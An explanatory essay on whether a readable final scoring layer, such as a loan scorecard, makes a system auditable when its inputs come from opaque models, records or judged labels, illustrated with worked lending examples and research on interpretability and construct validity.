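# Transparent final layers over opaque estimates: what can be audited and what stays hidden

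## Two-stage systems and the meaning of opacity

A transparent final layer is a last step in an automated system that a person can follow by hand, such as a points table, a weighted sum or a short list of rules. Lenders, courts and hospitals use scores that end this way. The inputs to that step are often much harder to trace. A machine-learning model may have estimated them, or a police force or a bank may have recorded them for its own purposes, and a person who reads the final step sees only the resulting values.

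Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable to people, disagree about whether such a last step makes the whole system auditable. In an audit, someone other than a system's builders examines it against stated criteria. An auditor might ask whether a lender treats two applicants with the same finances alike, or whether a court's risk score tracks reoffending, and both questions concern the earlier steps as well as the last one.

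### A loan decision in two stages

Write x for the raw material about one case and f for the whole system. A two-stage system then has the form

f(x) = g(h(x))

The upstream part, h, turns the raw material, x, into a few named numbers called intermediate values. The final layer, g, combines those numbers into a score or a decision and has no other access to x. Any learned model within h is called an upstream model. A computer sets a learned model's internal numbers by fitting examples, without anyone writing the rule down.

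Take an invented lender that scores applicants with this formula:

log-odds of repayment = 0.5 + 2a − 3b

Here a is income stability on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network, a learned model made of layers of many small weighted sums, estimates it from the applicant's bank transactions. The other input, b, is the share of the credit limit the applicant has used. One applicant has a = 0.60 and b = 0.40.

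| Part of the sum | Value | Where it comes from | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | | the lender's formula | +0.5 |
| Income stability, a | 0.60 | neural network, from bank transactions | +1.2 |
| Share of limit used, b | 0.40 | card balance divided by card limit | −1.2 |
| Log-odds | | | 0.5 |

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a probability of 0.75 is the same as odds of 3 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They can take any value, so a lender can add up contributions freely, and converting the total back with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) always gives a probability between 0 and 1. Log-odds of 0.5 give a probability of 0.62, which is above the 0.60 the lender requires, so the lender approves the loan.

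Statisticians call this kind of model a logistic regression. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models using logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

The applicant only narrowly qualifies. If the network had put income stability at 0.55, the probability would have been 0.599 and the lender would have refused. Anyone can check that calculation with a calculator, but can't tell from the formula whether 0.60 or 0.55 is the right number for this person.

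### Estimates, records and judged labels

Discussions of transparent scores often run together three situations that differ in where the hidden part sits.

In the strict case, a learned model estimates an input to the final layer, as the network does with a. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a commercial version, a hiring tool whose developer uses outside services to process résumés and recommendation letters, then computes a prediction from their outputs. The last model also receives the candidate's raw data, so the paper's formula is slightly more general than g(h(x)). The developer cannot probe those services as it could its own model, so even the builder of the final layer may lack inside access to the earlier stages.

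Sometimes the inputs are records that somebody else supplied. The lender's b, for example, depends on a balance and a limit that a card company reported. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives the more troubling example of scores that use a defendant's number of prior arrests to predict reoffending. Where police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same conduct, the score reflects that skew. Inspecting the algorithm or its code will not reveal the problem, which lies in how the police gathered the data.

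The remaining situation concerns the weights, which depend on the labels used in training. A label is the recorded outcome or judgement that a model learns to predict. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which each training example pairs an instance (such as a picture of an animal) with its label (the animal's name), and training searches for the function whose predictions deviate least from the labels. The obvious label for a lender is whether past borrowers repaid. If the lender instead fitted its weights to loan officers' verdicts on which applicants looked sound, the formula could look the same, but its output would be the probability that a loan officer would judge the applicant sound.

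Only the learned estimate makes a two-stage system in the strict sense. An investigator with access to the network can alter the transactions, run it again and see how a changes. An arrest count can't be rerun this way, and checking one means going back to the police. A loan officer's verdict is not on the path from x to f(x), because it served as a training label and influenced only the weights. Evidence about records and judged labels therefore bears on the strict case by analogy. It can show that a defect can pass unnoticed through a readable sum, but not how often learned estimates carry such defects or how hard those defects are to find.

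### Opaque to whom, and why

A system is opaque when people cannot find out how it arrived at an output. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the usual starting point, separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or government hides its method. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code or the mathematics behind it. The third is the complexity of trained models, which work at a scale and in a way that do not fit human reasoning, so even experts with all the code cannot say why a model gave a particular answer.

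The hypothetical lender could have all three kinds of opacity. It could keep its weights secret. It could publish them to applicants who don't know what a logarithm is. Even the engineers who trained its network might not understand it. A simple final layer by itself only removes complexity from g, and applicants learn nothing from a one-line formula that the lender keeps secret.

Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) treats it as a relation between a person and a system. This builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for whom a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. Müller calls opacity shallow when the people affected do not know what a system does but the institution using it could find out. It is standard, or "black box", opacity when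 the analysts do not know either, and deep when they could not know even after their best efforts. If the lender refuses an applicant without giving a reason, the applicant faces at least shallow opacity, and whether it is also standard or deep depends on the network.

How much of the problem is shallow is disputed. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that people often overstate technical opacity, and they focus instead on deliberate opacity. Organisations excuse it, they write, by citing trade secrecy or warning that applicants will game the system to win favourable decisions they do not merit. Yet an organisation can disclose a good deal about even an inscrutable model, including what kind of data it was trained on, its main design choices and its error rates for different groups. That seems right. An auditor would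 learn a lot if the lender published how far its network's estimates tend to miss, and for whom, but the applicant with 0.60 would still not know where that number came from.

Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy and considers the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular run, with its hardware and data. Having one kind does not guarantee having another. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but did not know about coding errors in them until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, computed the same function with both and compared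 the results.

The same can happen in a lender's calculation. If the code truncated a to one decimal place, 0.59 would become 0.5, and the lender would refuse an applicant who qualifies under the published formula. The published formula gives functional transparency of the final layer, but an auditor who wants to know what happened to one applicant also needs the code and the record of the run. The skewed arrest counts also fall under run transparency, which for Creel includes knowing how the data were collected.

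Training is also opaque. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, not knowing which real-world patterns a trained model has encoded, from learning opacity, not understanding how its weights evolved during training. Learning opacity persists even for designers who can watch every step. Stein and Raidl attribute it to the way small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update feeds back into the next, and the course of training is sensitive to the data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. If the lender trained two networks on the same transactions from different starting weights, they might disagree about an applicant, and nobody might be able to explain why.

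### Three senses of a transparent model

"Transparent" is as loose a word as "opaque". Lipton splits it into three properties that a model can have separately.

A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. A weighted sum with thousands of terms is not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a long rule list.

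A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Lipton notes that the inputs must therefore be interpretable themselves, which rules out models that use anonymous or heavily engineered features. This requirement matters a great deal for two-stage systems.

Algorithmic transparency originally concerned the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. The term's meaning has since shifted, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it for models whose mathematical path from input to output can be inspected, which is closer to what most people would expect it to mean.

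The lender's final layer is plainly simulatable, and its training is well understood. Decomposability is harder to establish. The share of the limit used meets this criterion easily because it is one number divided by another. Income stability has an intuitive name, but whether the number has an intuitive explanation depends on what the network does with the transactions. *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an earlier KDnuggets essay by the same author, asked whether the real choice is between simple models on uninterpretable features and uninterpretable models on simple features. A two-stage system can avoid that choice by giving the engineered features ordinary names, but only if the names are accurate.

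Even when the inputs have good names, their weights need careful reading because each weight depends on which other inputs the model includes. Lipton notes that flu risk can have a positive or negative association with vaccination, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Likewise, the lender's weight of 2 on income stability holds only when b is the other input. It could shrink or change sign if the lender added a third input, such as years in the current job.

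### Whether a number measures what its name says

Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a number measures the thing it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea into the study of algorithms. They point out that many systems depend on things nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or the risk of reoffending, and have to infer them from things that can be observed. Every such inference rests on assumptions that can be wrong.

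Jacobs and Wallach give an example that involves no learned model. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid into an account over a one-month window. Human Rights Watch found that someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and could lose benefits as a result. The system added the wages correctly, but the total did not represent the claimant's monthly income. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers might have caught the fault by checking whether the figure stayed the same whatever day the window began.

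Labels can fail in the same way. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care with models whose label is future cost, on the assumption that cost reflects need. Patients with poorer access to care run up lower costs than others with the same needs, so the models understate their needs even if they predict costs perfectly.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that construct validity is always a matter of degree, to be supported with evidence rather than checked off. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models used as judges in evaluations. For the lender's network, useful evidence would include whether the estimate *a* agrees with other measures of stable income, whether it holds steady when the transaction window shifts by a week, and whether it varies with something irrelevant, such as the applicant's choice of bank. A nurse on a fixed salary whose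 pay arrives on irregular dates would make a good test case.

People disagree about how much a readable last step helps an audit when that step depends on a number like a. One side, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for interpretable models and on concept bottleneck models (networks that first predict named concepts and then compute their output from those predictions alone), holds that a readable final layer gives people something real to check and correct. The other side makes the relocation claim, which is that the final layer only moves the system's opacity upstream, in the lender's case into the estimate of a, without reducing the total.

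## What an additive final score lets a reader check

Most readable final layers in lending are additive scores, which add up a separate contribution from each input. How much they help an audit depends on what a person can work out from the sum alone.

### Building a scorecard

A scorecard is an additive score in the form of a points table. To build one, a lender takes past borrowers whose outcomes it knows and cuts each input into ranges called bins. The share of the credit limit used might have bins for under 10%, 10% to 30%, 30% to 50% and so on. The lender then replaces each bin with its weight of evidence (WoE). With the symbols renamed to suit the running example, the formula that Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, give is

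WoE = ln((r / R) / (d / D))

Here r and d are the numbers of borrowers in the bin who repaid and who defaulted, and R and D are the totals across all bins.

Suppose 8,000 past borrowers repaid and 2,000 defaulted. The 30% to 50% bin holds 2,400 (30%) of those who repaid and 800 (40%) of those who defaulted, so its weight of evidence is ln(0.30 / 0.40), or −0.29. The log-odds of repayment for all borrowers are ln(8,000 / 2,000), or 1.39. Adding −0.29 gives 1.10, which is the log-odds within the bin, ln(2,400 / 800). The weight of evidence is therefore how much being in this bin shifts the log-odds if the lender knows nothing else about the borrower.

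The lender usually has several pieces of evidence, and they overlap. Someone who uses most of a credit limit may also have missed payments, and adding both shifts in full would count some evidence twice. Logistic regression deals with this by fitting a coefficient for each input, and the lender multiplies the input's weight of evidence by that coefficient.

Log-odds are awkward to read, so the lender's last step is a cosmetic conversion to points, using points = offset + factor × log-odds. For 20 extra points to mean doubled odds, the factor must be 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9. For even odds to score 600, the offset must be 600. The same conversion applies to the running example, which uses raw inputs instead of bins, and turns 0.5 + 2a − 3b into roughly 614 + 58a − 87b. The applicant with a = 0.60 and b = 0.40 scores 614, against a cutoff of 612.

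### Curves in place of weights

A single weight of −3 on b makes each extra percentage point of card use equally harmful. In reality, going from 5% to 15% of the limit might not matter, while going from 85% to 95% might matter a lot. A generalised additive model allows for this by giving each input its own curve:

log-odds = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A scorecard is an additive model in which every curve is a step function. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that additive models are easy to read when the curves are few and smooth, since a person can plot each one separately.

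The explainable boosting machine is a recent way to learn the curves. It fits a very small decision tree to the model's remaining errors using only one input, adds a small fraction of that tree to the model, and moves on to the next input (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*). After up to ten thousand rounds, it merges all the trees for each input into one curve. XGBoost, a widely used black-box method, also adds up many small trees, but each tree can mix several inputs, so the total does not separate into one curve per input.

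Explainable boosting machines can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which are harder to read. A pair term is only a correction added to the two inputs' separate curves, so reading it alone can mislead. In data from Lending Club, an American lending platform, one pair term seemed to imply that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans, although the separate curves for income and loan size both made sense. Schwartz and colleagues found that adding nine pair terms improved F1, a common measure of classification quality, by at most 0.4%, so a lender could leave them out.

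### Scores in small whole numbers

Doctors often use scores simple enough to memorise. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, give the example of CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A score of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a score of 6 means 18.2%. A panel of experts chose the items and their point values.

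Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, learns such scores from data. It searches over small whole-number points for the score that minimises

average prediction loss + λ × (number of items in the score)

The constant λ is the loss in accuracy that the builder will accept to drop one item. The builder can also add other requirements. The search can end with a certificate of optimality, which is a proof that no other score meeting the same requirements fits the training data better. If a certified score predicts badly on the training data, an auditor can therefore attribute this to overly strict requirements rather than a careless search.

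Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is quicker but often works badly. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) give the example of weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Rounding removes half of the inputs and gives the strongest the same weight as the third. Their algorithm, which takes minutes, first finds a small set of inputs with accurate unrounded weights, then collects other sets that do almost as well. For each set, it tries many multipliers before rounding the weights one at a time.

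The result is a pool of scores, and the user picks one. For predicting whether a breast lesion is malignant, Liu and colleagues show two five-item scores from the same data. One includes whether the lesion is oval, and the other has whether the patient is at least 45 in its place. Their test AUCs are 0.853 and 0.859. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone auditing a published score can ask why the builder chose it over others that perform almost equally well. Both scores also depend on someone's judgement of whether the lesion's shape is irregular, and a reader can't check that judgement by redoing the arithmetic.

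### Four checks on one loan applicant

With the formula and both inputs, the applicant in the running example can redo the sum and catch a lender whose system returned anything other than log-odds of 0.5. A formula with few inputs also leaves less room for typing errors. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, needs more than 130 answers. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of questionnaires will contain a mistake. With two inputs, the same error rate would affect about 2% of applications.

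The sign of each weight determines whether raising its input raises or lowers the odds of repayment, and this direction is the same for everyone. Raising a by 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^0.2, or about 1.22, whatever b is, while raising b by 0.1 multiplies them by e^−0.3, or about 0.74.

Anyone can also calculate what would change the decision. The lender requires a probability of 0.60, which is log-odds of 0.405, so this applicant's a could fall to 0.553, or b could rise to 0.431, before the lender refused. Someone with a = 0.55 and b = 0.40 misses the cutoff by 0.0055 and would qualify by lowering b by 0.002. On a card with a $5,000 limit, that means paying off about $10. Raising a by 0.003 would also work, but the formula doesn't show what change in a bank account would raise it by that much.

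An auditor can also list every input to the final layer. The formula has no term for sex, race or postcode, so the final layer can't use them directly. The list also shows what a score leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this. But the list covers only the last step. The lender's network takes bank transactions as input, and payments to a church or a maternity shop could influence its estimate of *a*.

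These checks are exact, and they narrow what is left to investigate. If b is right, the only thing about the network that matters for this applicant's approval is whether the correct value of a is above or below 0.553.

### Why a weight is not a cause

Each check concerns the score, but readers can easily mistake the results for facts about borrowers. The weight of −3 on b means that among past borrowers with the same a, those who had used more of their limit repaid less often. Losing a job could have caused both the higher use and the missed repayments. An applicant who borrows from a friend to pay down the card gains points without becoming more able to repay.

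Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because they leave the weights themselves poorly determined. Suppose the lender adds c, the share of months in which the applicant spent less than they earned, and that c is almost equal to a for nearly everyone in the training data. Then 2a, a + c and 5a − 3c all give nearly the same scores on that data. A slightly different sample of borrowers could tip the training towards any of them, and under 5a − 3c the lender would seem to be punishing people for saving. The choice matters for unusual applicants:

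| Terms for a and c | Log-odds if a = 0.60, b = 0.40, c = 0.50 | Probability | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a | 0.5 | 0.622 | approve |
| a + c | 0.4 | 0.599 | refuse |
| 5a − 3c | 0.8 | 0.690 | approve |

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a model of New York apartment prices that gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because the model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms. Mumuni and Mumuni describe techniques that separate what each input explains alone from what it shares with others, but a reader with only the points table can't apply them.

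### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that using a readable model for high-stakes decisions usually doesn't reduce accuracy. Simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally well when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. In her work on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%, while reading the models and then fixing the data improved performance much more. In Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

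Rudin offers a technical reason to expect this elsewhere. A finite dataset usually permits many models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, and she calls these the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The argument is plausible but isn't a proof, and she presents it as a theory. The same abundance of good models allowed three different formulas in the table above, which is a reason not to read a model's weights as facts about the world.

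Rudin also objects to keeping the black box and explaining it with a second model. If the second model always agreed with the first and computed the same thing, the lender could use the second model instead. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about the first model in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

She therefore suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stronger rule to require deployers to prove that no interpretable model performs nearly as well, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely qualify.

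Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and more expertise to build.

For a two-stage system, the more important limit is Rudin's condition that the features already mean something, which is close to Lipton's demand for interpretable inputs. A list of bank transactions does not meet this condition until something turns it into a quantity such as income stability. Images have the same problem. For them, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as the head of a particular bird, and add up the similarities. A reader can follow that sum, but the network also learned how to measure similarity, so the system has the same two stages as the lender's. Rudin's case is strongest where no upstream model is needed.

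### A lending model with readable sub-scores

Credit bureau data come close to that situation. In 2018 FICO challenged researchers to produce an explainable model of loan default, and a team that included Rudin entered one with two readable layers. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the entry. The data covered about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 features each. The label recorded whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years.

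The team sorted the features into ten groups of one to four, such as those about the length of a credit history. Each group has a small scorecard that produces its own probability of default, pₖ. The final layer combines the ten:

probability of default = σ(constant + α₁p₁ + … + α₁₀p₁₀), where σ converts log-odds into a probability as before

No α can be negative, so a worse sub-score can never improve the final result. The team imposed similar limits inside the sub-scores, because without them a model might treat a longer credit history as a risk. Each sub-score has a points table that a reader can inspect. For the feature ExternalRiskEstimate, for instance, a value below 64 adds 1.799 points and a value of 81 or more subtracts 1.094.

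The structure did not reduce accuracy. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.806, against 0.800 for XGBoost on the same binned features. A single-layer version scored 0.805, so the sub-scores help the reader more than they improve prediction.

This model is about as transparent as published lending models get, but one of its inputs, ExternalRiskEstimate, is still opaque. It combines other risk markers, and the points table does not show how. One of the ten sub-scores depends on that input alone.

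### What simple models cost in accuracy

Results from other credit data are less uniform:

| Data | Study | Readable model | Its AUC | XGBoost AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO home-equity applications | Chen and colleagues | two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Lending Club loans | Schwartz and colleagues | logistic regression | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| Lending Club loans | Schwartz and colleagues | explainable boosting machine | 0.674 | 0.669 |
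| Taiwanese credit cards | Kanziga and colleagues | logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| East African household survey | Kanziga and colleagues | logistic regression | 0.854 | 0.873 |

The choice of model makes little difference on the Lending Club data, and Schwartz and colleagues were able to cut the features from more than 80 to ten with little loss in performance. They did not tune their baseline models extensively, so small differences between those models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

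The Taiwanese gap matters financially to a lender. Out of 10,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, XGBoost would rank about 560 more correctly than logistic regression. But Kanziga and colleagues didn't compare XGBoost with an explainable boosting machine, which might close some of that gap while remaining readable. Their East African figures concern who has a bank account, not who repays.

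They also tested a hybrid that adds an XGBoost correction to the logistic regression. It reached 0.776 on the Taiwanese data, but by their measure the correction supplied more than 30% of the result for 65% of cardholders. In East Africa, the share of people in this less readable group was 18 percentage points higher among rural people than urban people, and 32 points higher among people with at most primary education than among the better educated. The measure may explain part of these gaps, because it compares the size of the correction with the predicted probability and so tends to classify low predictions as less readable.

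In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) found much larger losses when they simplified a readable equation in stages. They used PR-AUC, a measure suited to rare outcomes. Guessing scores about the share of positive cases, which is 0.10 here. On loan data, cutting 42 features to about seven left the score almost unchanged, at 0.885, but turning the result into a points card dropped it to 0.329. However, they split every feature at its median without searching for better cut-points. In Chen and colleagues' data, well-chosen bins raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.771 to 0.801, so crude cuts probably explain more of the loss than the points format does.

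A reader can also catch a problem with the simplified loan rule without running the model. The rule's conditions include the total interest received and the size of the last payment, which a lender learns only after making the loan. A lender could use the model to monitor existing borrowers but not to screen new applicants, and its high accuracy doesn't show how accurately anyone could screen them.

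### Whether people use what they can see

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how people work with a readable model in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features, and only some of them could see its weights. The versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

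In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow their model more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although participants would on average have done better by accepting the model's predictions.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people with a black box did (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

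The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, with 800 people, except among those who saw a message pointing out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers attribute the effect to the extra numbers distracting people from the apartment itself. A lender could have loan officers record a judgement before seeing the score, and could flag unusual applicants. However, the experiments involved lay people and apartments, and loan officers may behave differently.

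The researchers found the model's weakness by reading its weights. They saw how much each bathroom added to the predicted price and designed an apartment to exploit that. An auditor with time to think could use the formula in the same way.

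## The argument that opacity only moves upstream, and the replies

Any black box can have a transparent final layer. In a system written as f(x) = g(h(x)), h can be the black box itself and g the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The final layer is then "score = h", which is as simple as a final layer can be, but an auditor learns nothing from it.

The same trick works with the lender's formula, even if b is accurate. Suppose an opaque model produces log-odds of F for each applicant. The lender can define

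a = (F − 0.5 + 3b) / 2

name the result "income stability", and publish 0.5 + 2a − 3b as before. Substituting this a into the formula gives back F. If the model puts an applicant with b = 0.40 at F = 0.9, the lender reports a = 0.80, and the sum 0.5 + 1.6 − 1.2 comes to 0.9. Anyone who redoes the sum will find it correct, although the opaque model alone determined the result.

Ordinary neural networks already have a transparent final layer over opaque estimates. A typical network that sorts cases into two classes ends in a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so its last step is a logistic regression on inputs that nobody has named. A transparent final layer therefore guarantees nothing unless something restricts the intermediate values.

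### Which restrictions matter

Keeping the number of intermediate values small makes g easy to work through by hand, but it isn't enough because it doesn't limit h. The identity construction, for example, needs only one intermediate value.

If the lender publicly commits to keeping a between 0 and 1, a reader can predict some decisions without knowing anything about the network. Anyone who has used 70% or more of their limit will be rejected, because even a = 1 is too low for approval, and anyone who has used 3% or less will be approved, because even a = 0 is enough. Between those levels, the decision still depends on the network. For someone with b = 0.40, for example, the probability must lie between 0.33 and 0.79, a range that includes the cutoff of 0.60.

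The values also need a meaning that does not depend on the system, so that someone who has never seen the network could say what a should be for a given applicant. The a that the lender computed backwards from F fails this test, because it is defined only as whatever makes the sum equal F. Income stability could pass if the lender defined it as, for example, the share of an applicant's last 20 pay packets that were within 10% of their average. The network would then estimate that share from bank transactions, which is easier than calculating it from payslips.

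A transparent final layer, though, helps an auditor mainly because the values it uses can be tested separately. If the lender collects payslips from a few hundred applicants, an auditor can compare them with the network's estimates. Values of a computed backwards from F would probably match the payslips poorly. Without some comparison of this kind, nobody outside the lender can tell a genuine estimate of a from one computed backwards. Even values that match closely may carry information beyond what their names describe, a problem called leakage that researchers have measured in concept bottleneck models.

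Durán and Jongsma (2021) make an argument close to the relocation claim in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, which is about medical AI. They consider a black box, A, and a second, interpretable algorithm, P, meant to show how A works. For skin cancer, P might relate a mole's size, shape and colour to the diagnosis. A doctor who looks at P's output still has no good reason to believe that it represents A correctly, because P might group cases in a biased way or ignore variables that matter. Adding P therefore moves the question of opacity from A to P.

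This is a strong argument against explanations that a separate method produces afterwards, but it only partly applies to a two-stage system. An auditor with the code can confirm that the final layer is the last thing the system computes, so there is no doubt that g represents the last step correctly, and the remaining difficulty is with the inputs.

### Names and what they refer to

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argues that much of the apparent clarity of simple models comes from the names of their variables. His example is a diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but the mathematics does not depend on the words. Someone could replace them with random strings, or use the same code to model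 how room temperature and exercise affect sleep.

Wentworth accepts that the diagram is somewhat useful. But he thinks interpretability is about connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and a name doesn't make that connection. If researchers find a neuron that seems to respond to trees, they have to check that it does so reliably, and a variable that a programmer has named "tree" needs the same check. Unlike an unnamed neuron, the named variable can also give people the impression that they already know what it represents.

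If the lender renamed the "income stability" variable "z17", every decision would stay the same. But a reader who thought they understood "2 × income stability" would see that they had understood only the weight of 2, and not the quantity it multiplies.

A commenter on the essay agreed with the point but thought the title was too strong. Suppose a neural network needs N unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic model needs M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, people will understand neither. That seems right, but the count has to include the whole system. The lender's final layer has three parameters, and if its network has five million, the system has 5,000,003.

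Names also differ in the evidence for them. A card statement shows what b refers to, while the name of a is based only on what the lender hoped training would produce.

### Readable sums over unreadable inputs

Simple models sometimes owe their accuracy to heavily engineered inputs. Lipton cites his own work with colleagues on clinical time series, where linear models could approach the performance of more complex recurrent networks only by using inputs without an intuitive meaning. In this case, keeping g simple makes its inputs hard to interpret.

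Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, describe a linear model with few weights whose inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent something like a text or an image. Anyone can read the weights, but reasoning about them does not help much. Sokol and Vogt conclude that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient, because a person also has to interpret what they see. People can misinterpret a model even when its inputs are familiar. In a study by Bell and colleagues that Sokol and Vogt cite, people who looked at a decision tree tended to pick the top feature as the most important, which is not necessarily correct.

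*Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, drawing on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, argues that even a minimal model can be opaque if no evidence or theory links it to what it predicts. For example, a two-line formula that predicted loan default from the make of an applicant's phone would be easy to compute, but nobody would know why it worked or when it might stop working.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) distinguishes two forms of interpretability by design in medicine. In the strong form, the whole model is something like a regression or a decision tree. The moderate form combines deep learning with more readable components. Grote doubts that the strong form can replace the best deep networks where those perform very well, as they do on medical images. The moderate form is often a two-stage system. BagNets, for example, use a network to extract features from small patches of an image and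 a linear classifier to combine them. A reader can see how much each patch contributed to the result, but not what features the network extracted from that patch.

Grote's main example is a model by Barnett and colleagues that judges whether breast lesions are malignant by comparing them with learned prototypes. Expert radiologists had marked the edges of lesions in some of the training images, which gave the model a medical reference for which regions to use. The radiologists in the comparison had an AUC of 0.91, and the model's was about 0.07 lower.

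Those markings matter for the relocation claim because they tie part of h to something radiologists can check themselves. But this only works where the field already has the right concepts. Many diseases have no known biomarker (a measurable sign of the disease), so there may be no agreed quantity for an intermediate value to represent. Grote also asks whether a readable component built into the last layers gives more faithful explanations than one added on top afterwards. He leaves that question open, but still considers interpretability by design the most promising of the approaches he compares.

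### An error that the sum passes on

Suppose the lender's applicant is a nurse whose overtime varies. Of her last 20 pay packets, 12 were within 10% of their average, so the correct value of a is 0.60. But the network returns 0.50 because her pay arrives on irregular dates.

| | Correct estimate | Network's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income stability, a | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Constant | +0.5 | +0.5 |
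| 2a | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| −3b, with b = 0.40 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Log-odds | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Decision | approve | refuse |

The lender refuses someone its own rule would have approved. It has applied the published formula correctly, so if the nurse redoes the sum, she will only confirm the refusal.

The formula still helps an auditor who knows how large the network's errors are. A given error in a shifts every applicant's log-odds by the same amount, so the auditor can work out how often errors change a decision. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. About 17% of the applicants who should have a = 0.60 and b = 0.40 will get an estimate of a below 0.553 and be refused. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the figure is about 32%. In a single black box, a similar misreading of pay dates might matter a lot for one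 applicant and not at all for another. The formula doesn't include the size of the errors, so the auditor needs the payslips to measure it.

### Testing the parts separately

An auditor investigating the nurse's complaint has an easier job than one facing a single black box, because the auditor can redo the sum and compare b with a card statement. If both are correct, the fault must be in a or in the formula's weights, and the nurse's payslips can show whether it is in a. Sokol and Vogt note that additive models can still be studied piece by piece in this way even when they are large.

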